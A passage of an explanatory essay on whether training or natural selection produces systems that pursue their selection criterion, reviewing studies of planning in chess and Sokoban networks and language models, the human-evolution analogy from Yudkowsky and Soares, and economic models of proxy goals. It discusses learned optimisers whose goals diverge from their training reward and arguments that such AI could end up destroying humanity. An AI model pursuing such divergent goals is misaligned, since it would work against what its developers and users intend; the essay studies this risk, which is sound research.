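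The compression argument on its own is therefore a weak reason to expect search in networks trained by gradient descent. The argument from varied tasks still holds, because search is favored there for scoring better, however long the search program is. The amount of computation available is also less fixed than the objection assumes. A recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, can run for several rounds before it acts, and a language model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass through the network for every word. Trained networks will probably mix habit and search, with more search where new cases keep coming and shortcuts are few.

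### What a general agent has to know

A system can plan only if it can predict what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to make such predictions, however it was built or trained.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent receives a goal as an input and acts deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its behaviour then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability $P$ that an action in one state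 leads to another, and the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible performance, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 100 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,000.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. Suppose a robot's gripper sometimes drops things. We tell the robot to make 100 attempts and to use its first action to bet on whether more than 30 will succeed. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If we repeat this with other thresholds, we can use the point where its bet changes to estimate how often it expects the gripper to work.

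In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. But the result requires goals that take several steps, because an agent can choose perfectly for immediate outcomes without its behaviour revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

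The theorem only partly supports the second step. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, an agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, with an entry for every history and goal, would satisfy all the assumptions without ever comparing two plans. A world model is also not a goal. In this setting the experimenter supplies the goal, and the agent could use the same model equally well to deliver a parcel or to destroy it.

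### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans. The convincing experiments change the suspected plan and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Finding information about future actions inside the network isn't enough, because networks can contain information that they never use.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) did this for Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines a network with a separate tree search. The researchers studied the network without the search. On its own, the network processes a position once and proposes a move. It has a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version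 didn't, so that simple pattern-matching was less likely to be enough.

In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the resulting activations for one square at a time into the network's processing of the original board. If Leela looks ahead, the square it will move to after the opponent's reply should have an unusually large effect. Overwriting that square in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct move by an average amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the immediate move lands, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

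The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting this connection to zero did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 connections in the same component. A simple classifier could identify the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

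Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the choices of an earlier network combined with tree search. The findings therefore show that a network can learn to look ahead, but they are weaker evidence about whether rewarding a network for winning would be enough to teach it to do so.

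Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move each layer of the same network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the network's final output was a different one. The look-ahead mechanism was still active in these positions. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

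The training criterion did not cause these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues reran the tree search that generates the training targets, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average. They attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play that works in ordinary games but carries over to positions where it is wrong. So the network contains something like a search, but learned preferences can override it, and whether the network is an optimiser depends on the position.

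### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence that reward alone can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning that had no built-in model of the game or planning routine.

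For each square, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. A second classifier predicted how the agent would arrive there. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

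Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Into the network's activations they added the pattern for "never go here" along the short route and the pattern for the first step of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in most cases:

| What the edited plan concerned | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
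|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in a particular direction. A channel's activation at a square means "push the box this way from here". The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers wiped the 59 path channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they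 did the same to the other 37 channels.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers make it work on a larger grid. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but it solved a level on a 40 by 40 grid after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

This is search in the relevant sense, since the network constructs possible routes, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. Both sides of the argument about computing requirements would expect search to arise here, because the task has endless new levels and few shortcuts, and the network can take several rounds of computation before each move. Sokoban may be an unusually easy case, because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general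 learn to plan.

### Planning ahead in language models

Language models often plan by writing out steps before they answer. It is harder to establish whether they also plan without writing anything down. For this kind of planning, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. The same representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

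They credit the first causal evidence to a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that a representation of the rhyming word was active before the model wrote that word. When they altered the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed, which meets both conditions.

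Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model must first produce "an". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, whereas the two smallest always produced "a". Before producing the article, the larger models had active features (patterns of activity) that represented the coming noun. Switching these features off made the models less likely to produce "an" correctly, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the models' default.

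The evidence was weaker over longer stretches of text. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for a couplet's original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The model seems to have selected a rhyme sound early without writing the rest of the line to lead to it.

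Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why interventions are necessary. In models from three families, a classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it was more accurate in larger models. But changing those activations substantially affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. All the other models they tested kept referring back to the word at the end of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) is somewhat more positive. It reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, and stronger signs after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

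Planning generally increased with model size, so weak results at 14 billion parameters provide little evidence about much larger systems. The training method may also matter. In the initial training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict the next word, so failing to plan adds little to its error. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan, though their experiments don't test it.

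### A plan without a known goal

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their Sokoban network is a learned optimiser whose objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the network's path channels don't reflect path length. The network usually picks short routes only because they finish growing first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

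That difference is harmless, and finding it took a detailed study of a small network. The larger question of whether the network seeks reward or just seeks to get boxes onto targets is still open, because either goal would lead to the same planned pushes in every ordinary level. The three delivery robots that have goals present the same problem. Editing their planned route would send all three the wrong way, which would prove that they plan but would not distinguish between their goals.

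## Do humans pursue what natural selection selected them for?

Humans plan, and it is easier to find out what they want than what a neural network wants, because researchers can ask them and can watch what they do in surroundings very different from those in which they evolved. People who worry about advanced AI often cite humans as the main counterexample to the idea that selection makes a system pursue the selection criterion. For billions of years, natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it eventually produced animals that could plan a trip to the Moon but that also invented contraception to prevent pregnancy. They argue that if so much selection for spreading genes didn't make humans want to spread them, we shouldn't assume that training an AI on some measure will make it want to do well on that measure.

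### Executing adaptations

The biological half of this argument comes from a dispute in the 1980s about how to apply Darwin to human behaviour. Some researchers expected people to act in whatever way maximised their inclusive fitness in their present circumstances. For example, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social strategies within a species comes from a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

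Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, replied that this view confuses a process with its products. Natural selection resembles goal-seeking because designs that reproduce better become more common. Some brain mechanisms do seek goals, representing a state of the world and regulating behaviour until that state comes about. But this does not make evolution's "goal" the organism's own. Selection built today's organisms in the past, without foresight of the present. An organism behaves adaptively now only because it has mechanisms that selection built earlier, and only as far as present conditions resemble past ones in the respects those mechanisms depend on. Tooby and Cosmides apply this even to planning, because a person has to categorise a new situation before planning a response to it, and the categories come from the ancestral past.

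Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, concluded that counting people's children is a poor way to find out what selection designed their minds to do. For example, even if fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest offspring because they were the sickest to begin with.

Conversely, well-designed mechanisms can produce ruinous behaviour. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, though tobacco and cannabis had both reached them only recently. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that would last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to find wives. These smokers planned competently for a goal that damaged their fitness.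 Anyone who holds that people maximise fitness has to look for a hidden benefit in smoking. Symons saw no puzzle, because there was never any reason to expect smoking to be adaptive.

Tooby and Cosmides later summarized their view: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expanded on this in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Taste buds steered our ancestors towards sugar and fat when both were scarce. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors ate, but our taste buds haven't changed. Yudkowsky compares them to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

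The essay also claims that nobody who deliberately maximised fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is too strong, because one cookie does almost no harm. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives a better test. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious.

These writers all reject the third of the four steps set out earlier, the claim that the system's goal is the selection criterion. They also reject the fourth as a general expectation, because behaviour that served fitness in the past will serve it in new conditions only if those conditions resemble the old ones. None of them doubts that the second step holds for humans, because people obviously plan.

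### From biology to AI

Hubinger and colleagues used humans, in contrast to plants, to illustrate how a learned optimiser's goal can differ from its base objective. Plants fail the second of the four steps, whereas humans pass it but fail the third. Because human brains search for plans, they can find actions with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. Some new actions, such as deciding not to have children, may do very badly by evolution's measure, so the fourth step can fail as well.

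Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, uses the analogy as a refutation. Item 16 argues that even hard training on an exact loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, doesn't create an internal copy of that function which the AI goes on pursuing in new conditions. Its evidence is that humans, "the only case we know about", don't pursue inclusive fitness. This argument denies both the third and fourth steps.

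A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that selection always produces systems that pursue its criterion, and item 16 of *AGI Ruin* uses humans as that counterexample against proposals that assume the claim. One case is much weaker evidence of how often selection will fail in this way. For that, *AGI Ruin* relies on a separate theoretical argument that training will find stand-in goals before it finds the criterion itself.

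*AGI Ruin* also splits the fourth step in two. Human abilities carried over to new conditions well enough for Moon landings, while human goals stopped keeping people close to what selection favoured. In Yudkowsky's account, the link with fitness survived the arrival of farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year burst of human progress, until contraception and other modern technology broke it suddenly, near the end. So even in the bluntest statement of the case, human behaviour served fitness until recently.

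*A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, makes a point that casts doubt on the hope that a system clever enough to understand its selection criterion will adopt it. Apes ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't have worked out that eating served their fitness. Humans can follow that reasoning but still eat because they are hungry.

*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection that humans do care somewhat about reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans care about things like friendship, love and family, which were only correlated with spreading genes, and that new technology keeps weakening that correlation. They expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way humans care about fitness would eventually invent things that are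 to kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

This goes well beyond refuting the third and fourth steps. It predicts that a goal close to the right one is worth little once the system has enough technology. It also replaces the selection criterion with the builders' wishes. Natural selection has no wishes, so the human case provides no evidence about the fifth premise, that the criterion matches the intended goal.

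### Fitness as a conscious goal

"Humans don't pursue fitness" can mean that they don't represent fitness as a goal, that they don't act as if they did, or that their behaviour has stopped serving it. People could have no concept of fitness and still behave exactly as maximising it would require. Showing that people don't represent fitness as a goal is therefore enough to refute the third step, but refuting the fourth requires showing that their behaviour has stopped serving fitness.

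The claim about representation is easy to support. *Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, points out that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. The concept of inclusive fitness is even newer, so for nearly all of human history nobody could have pursued inclusive fitness under that description.

People could still have aimed at something close to it, such as having as many surviving descendants as possible, and some kings and nobles probably did. But most parents seem to care about their children and not about the genes in them. An article in Discover magazine notes that people adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. *A lot of people want kids* describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. It predicts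 that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it. This can't be tested yet, but it seems right, and a parent who wanted to spread genes would be appalled by the treatment. A handful of people may care about their genes as such, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but the claim that everyone else doesn't is about as secure as claims about human motives get.

### Did small families pay off in later descendants?

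It is harder to show that people don't even act as if they sought fitness. Falling birth rates look like clear evidence. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a decline from more than four children per woman to around two, which in African countries began only about three decades before they wrote. They also describe Daniel Vining's 1986 challenge to evolutionary biologists, which was that in societies where fertility had fallen or was falling, high-status families did not use their greater resources to have more children.

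But fewer births need not mean fewer descendants. Mace remarks in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited resources, and each extra child leaves less for the others. Some theorists have therefore proposed that having few children is a long-term strategy, in which parents pass on education and money and end up with more descendants several generations later. For this to work, a couple who have two children instead of four must get at least twice as many later descendants from each child.

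*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The study used population registers to trace their descendants to the end of 2009, by which time the cohort had nearly all the grandchildren it would ever have. It estimated each person's long-term fitness by multiplying the number of additional children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the original person, then adding up the results. For instance, a grandchild has a relatedness of one quarter, so a grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children added 0.4.

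People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more. Weaker advantages remained two generations later. But coming from a small family did not help people leave more descendants, and estimated long-term fitness was slightly higher, by 0.12 standard deviations, among those from the largest families. Parents of seven therefore had many more children than parents of two, with no reduction in how many descendants each child was estimated to leave.

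The cohort's family sizes support the same conclusion. Long-term fitness rose almost linearly with a person's number of children (a correlation of 0.84), without leveling off even for the largest families. If small families were a good long-term strategy, fitness should have peaked at an intermediate family size. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

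High status did not make up for having fewer children. Sons of high-status parents had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them stayed childless. This advantage disappeared in the next generation, and in the generation after that it had become a deficit by 2009, largely because these families had their children later.

The study is observational, and couples who have many children may differ from others in health or temperament. It also covers one part of a country with a strong welfare state, where having many siblings may disadvantage a child less than it would elsewhere. But earlier work on European and American populations found the same over a single generation, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that limiting fertility in modern populations is unlikely to raise fitness even in the long run.

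Their measure counts only a person's own descendants, whereas inclusive fitness also counts help to other relatives. Such help could make up for having fewer children only if it were very effective. A person's relatedness to a child is one half and to a niece or nephew one quarter, so the help would have to result in two extra nieces or nephews for each child the person forgoes.

Sperm banks provide evidence against the idea that modern people pursue fitness but wrongly believe that a few well-educated children are the best way to get it. Donating sperm takes little effort, a child conceived this way carries as many of the donor's genes as one he raises, and other people pay for the upbringing. A man who wanted to maximise his fitness would pay to donate, but *A lot of people want kids* points out that the banks have to pay donors. (They also pay egg donors, but that is weaker evidence because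 egg donation involves injections and a minor operation.) The supplement adds that most tyrants in history never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. For rich countries, at least, there is strong evidence that people don't act even roughly as fitness-maximisers would.

### Closer to the optimum in small-scale societies

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their circumstances, often predict human behaviour well by assuming that people maximise fitness. *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography* (Low, 2024) credits this approach with "striking advances". Goodman and colleagues review some of the findings. Across a range of pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or status had more children. Some studies also found that family sizes in such societies were close to the number that leaves the most descendants, after accounting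 for how extra siblings harm each child's prospects, but other research disputes this. Some of these people herd animals and grow crops, so the match, where it exists, extends slightly beyond the hunter-gatherer life in which most human evolution took place.

This is evidence that people in small-scale societies often act roughly as if they sought fitness, but not that they actually seek it. Tooby and Cosmides make the point with foraging. An animal stripping a berry bush should leave once the bush yields less per minute than the average for the whole area, including travel time, and real foragers roughly obey this rule. Explaining why they do so requires identifying the mechanisms in the animal and the past conditions that shaped them. In a small-scale society, a person who wants sex, status and healthy children will do much the same things as one who wants to spread genes. Similarly, the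 door-seeking and scanner-seeking robots behaved alike until someone repainted the door.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, whose theory Goodman and colleagues tested against its rival, holds that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these. For most of human history, these motives helped people leave descendants, because wealth and status closely predicted whether their children would survive and reproduce. In industrial economies, labour markets give people far more room to compete, while almost every child survives and few adults are too poor to have children, so the same motives now produce small families. This fits the Swedish results, in which a small family raised the children's status and income but produced no extra descendants.

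### Eight billion people

Critics of the evolutionary argument reply that humans are one of the most successful species on Earth by any count of genes. There are more than eight billion humans and probably fewer than a million other great apes. Most people still want children, and most have them. If an AI met its selection criterion as well as humans have met theirs, one might call its training a success.

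This reply is partly correct. The human population grew so fast mainly because far fewer children died, partly thanks to vaccines and sewers invented by people who loved them. Parental love is a stand-in goal, and in this respect it has served fitness better in new conditions than in the old ones. But natural selection works on differences between members of a population, so we cannot infer from the size of the species whether its members act in the ways that selection favours. A couple who stop at one child leave fewer descendants than they could have, however large the population is.

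People in the Swedish cohort had an average of 1.7 children each, and every child carries half of a parent's genes, so they passed on an average of 0.85 copies of each gene. If every later generation did the same, the average would shrink to about 0.2 copies after ten generations. When Goodman and colleagues wrote in 2012, more than half of the world's population already had fertility below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman.

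The claim that human behaviour has stopped serving fitness is therefore the weakest of the three. It is false for most of human history and overstated today, since people still have children, though far fewer than they could raise. It may come true if fertility stays below replacement, or if people become able to trade their DNA for better health.

Selection could also close the gap again. The Swedish data show that people with more children end up with more descendants, so any heritable trait that leads to larger families should spread, although the study had no genetic data to look for one. Such a trait could be a stronger wish for children or a dislike of contraception, and needn't involve any interest in fitness.

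## Why would selection install stand-in goals instead of its own criterion?

Wanting the selection criterion itself helps only an agent that can work out what serves it. An animal that wanted only descendants, and treated food, sex and safety as means to that end, would have no reason to overeat or to court a mate it couldn't have young with. It might outbreed animals with cruder wants, but only if it could work out which actions lead to more descendants. Most agents can't work out what serves the criterion, for several reasons.

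One reason is that results arrive too late and too rarely to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who cares only about offspring, and doesn't know which option is better, tries each once and commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. It picks B one time in three. Even after five trials of each, which would produce fifteen offspring on average, it would still pick B about 14% of the time. An individual born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Leaving aside the trials, it has 1.67 offspring on average, against 1.56 for an individual that tries each option once, so its type doubles in number relative to the other in about ten generations.

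The agent may also lack the knowledge, or even the concept, that it would need to pursue the criterion itself. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that mutation can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but that it is far harder for mutation to build a brain that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and how that figure varies with the partner's age and health. Likewise, if some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour the strength of liking that works best, however complicated the effects of vitamin A are. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give the example that people start life not knowing whether their immune system is compatible with a potential mate's, but compatible mates appear to smell good to them. This compatibility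 affects the health of their children.

Even an agent with the right knowledge may not have time to use it. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), Robson compares this problem to the one faced by the chess program Deep Blue. Only the final result counts in chess, but no program can calculate every line to the end of the game. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position by the pieces left and other features. The weights for such a score could come from analyzing many complete games. A queen would then get a high weight because players who keep theirs tend to win.

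### Why have goals at all?

Even when agents know so little, selection often gives them goals instead of fixed responses. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) explains why. An individual repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Each outcome is a rate of consumption, which determines an expected rate of producing offspring. If the individual values each outcome by its expected offspring rate, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities is enough for it to adapt to any pair of gambles and maximize its expected number of offspring. Conversely, an individual following any rule that does this well for every pair of gambles must choose as if it had this utility function.

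The solution divides the work between selection and learning. Food's effect on reproduction stays much the same for many generations, so selection can build in a taste for it. Where to find food changes too quickly for that, so the individual has to learn it. Animals do seem able to learn this kind of thing. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the best possible payoff.

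### How strong should a taste be?

Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong a taste selection would favour. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some fruit. It succeeds (for instance, by surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. The agent sees an imperfect signal of each probability and uses one rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to it and failure 0, and the act of accepting is worth a further $y$, whatever happens afterwards. If $\delta$ is its estimate of how much accepting improves its chances, it accepts when

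$$y + \delta > 0$$

An agent with $y = 0$ wants only success, which is the criterion. If $y$ is positive, the agent also likes eating for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of $y$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{E}[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If it interprets its signals correctly, the best $y$ is zero, and wanting only the criterion is optimal. If it misjudges close cases, a taste can correct the error.

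In one example, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true $q$ is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An animal would be in a similar position if it could tell how much good a fruit would do it but had no idea how dangerous it was to go hungry. If the agent takes both signals at face value, it is undecided when they are equal, even though accepting then succeeds half the time on average and rejecting only a third of the time. When the agent estimates an advantage of $\delta$ for accepting, the true advantage averages $1/6 + \delta/2$. This is zero at $\delta = -1/3$, so the best taste is $y = 1/3$.

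The chances of success are as follows, with two rows added for an agent that knows the true $q$.

| What the agent wants | Knows the risk of going hungry? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | No | 50.0% |
| Success, plus a taste for eating of 1/3 | No | 52.5% |
| Success only | Yes | 55.6% |
| Success, plus a taste for eating of 1/3 | Yes | 50.0% |

The taste helps an ignorant agent but harms an informed one, because it makes the informed agent eat every fruit it finds. For agents with partial knowledge, the best taste shrinks as knowledge improves. If the signal of $q$ is correct in half of all cases and noise in the rest, and the agent can't tell which, the best taste is about 0.10. If the signal is correct nine times out of ten, the best taste is about 0.02.

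Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection cannot avoid the problem by improving the agent's beliefs if $q$ differs from one kind of situation to another and the agent uses the same rule in all of them. Whatever the rule, the best taste is then zero for only one value of $q$. They admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but defend the assumption by arguing that any brain must process information coarsely compared with the variety of situations it meets.

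In this model, how strong a taste an agent has for an activity depends on the agent's mistakes, not on how valuable the activity is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however much courtship matters to its reproduction. But people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, presumably because they rarely have reliable information that holding off would be a good idea. Predicting which stand-in goals selection will produce therefore requires knowing what the agent tends to get wrong, as well as the selection criterion.

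Tastes can even depend on which options are in view. Hunting conditions change quickly and visibly, so a hunter who believes a trip is too dangerous is often right. A belief that food will stay plentiful is less reliable, because many good years can precede a famine. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can therefore favor agents who find it unpleasant to leave an available steak uneaten. Their beliefs then affect whether they hunt more than whether they eat. This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner to avoid eating them, and why a want can work against someone's plans without being a malfunction.

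The model explains why selection would add stand-ins to the criterion, but its agent still wants success as well, whereas humans mostly don't represent fitness as a goal at all. Rayo and Robson's model helps explain this difference. If the individual knows everything relevant that its ancestors' experience could have revealed, a utility function equal to the number of offspring is optimal. Otherwise, selection can produce the best choices by adding a term for actions such as eating, and this term has a larger effect when the inherited information is more precise relative to the individual's own. But the number of offspring depends on the individual's actions and the state of the world, so a utility function that mentions only actions and the state of the world can produce the same choices, and an animal could have such a function without any concept of offspring.

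### Searching for the best reward

These models assume that selection finds the best utility function. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead searched for it by computer. They gave many candidate reward functions to a simulated learner, let it learn for a lifetime under each, and scored the lifetimes by a separate measure of fitness. The learner had no access to its fitness unless the reward included it.

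In one experiment, the learner lived on a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food and water in two different corners that varied between lifetimes. Eating removed the learner's hunger for one step, and it gained one point of fitness for every step without hunger. Drinking added no fitness, but the learner couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The learner estimated the long-run reward of each action in each situation, usually took the action with the highest estimate, and updated its estimates as it went.

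Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for each step the learner was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 if it was only hungry, 1.0 if it was only thirsty and 0.5 if it was neither. It penalised thirst by 0.04 while the learner was hungry, which was nearly all the time. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone had some penalty of this kind. But learners didn't eat often enough if the reward for not being thirsty was too large.

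A second experiment put food in boxes. A learner had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so fitness stayed at zero whatever the learner did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Learners with that reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, but were ready to use the food as soon as it appeared. Learners rewarded only for fitness had to start learning from scratch at the halfway point. This is the clearest case for stand-in goals, because fitness gave learners no feedback for half their lives.

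In the food and water experiment, a reward based on fitness would have been enough with unlimited time, because this kind of learning eventually finds the best policy for its reward, and the best policy for eating includes drinking. The penalty for thirst helped because it let the learner discover the value of water sooner.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether stand-in goals make up for an agent's limits. A simulated bird searched for worms in a 3 by 3 grid of dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers' goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. They could reward it for eating and also for doing things it hadn't done recently in its current situation, which in effect rewarded novelty. They then varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan.

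With no planning, the bird moved at random and the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, it could always find a route to the next worm, and no reward did better than one given only for eating. In between, rewarding novelty as well improved its performance greatly, in some cases by as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

In another test, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only from the same square. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147.

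| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.009 |
| Best reward found, mostly for novelty | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where worms could be and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for the criterion did far worse than one that moved at random. With a reward mostly for something else, the same bird ate about two thirds as many worms as a bird without its limits on memory and planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, and that the benefit shrinks as designers become able to build a wider range of agents.

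A stand-in goal can also work in new surroundings if the agent has the same weakness there. In a third test, two squares in the middle of the grid were dark and the bird couldn't tell them apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the dark area, expecting sometimes to cross it, and coming out on the side it had entered. The best reward penalised the bird for being where its predictions failed, so it took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8. With the same reward on a grid with a strong fan, which the bird's model of the world also couldn't represent, it ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 33.5 when rewarded only for eating and 80.6 with a reward tuned to that grid.

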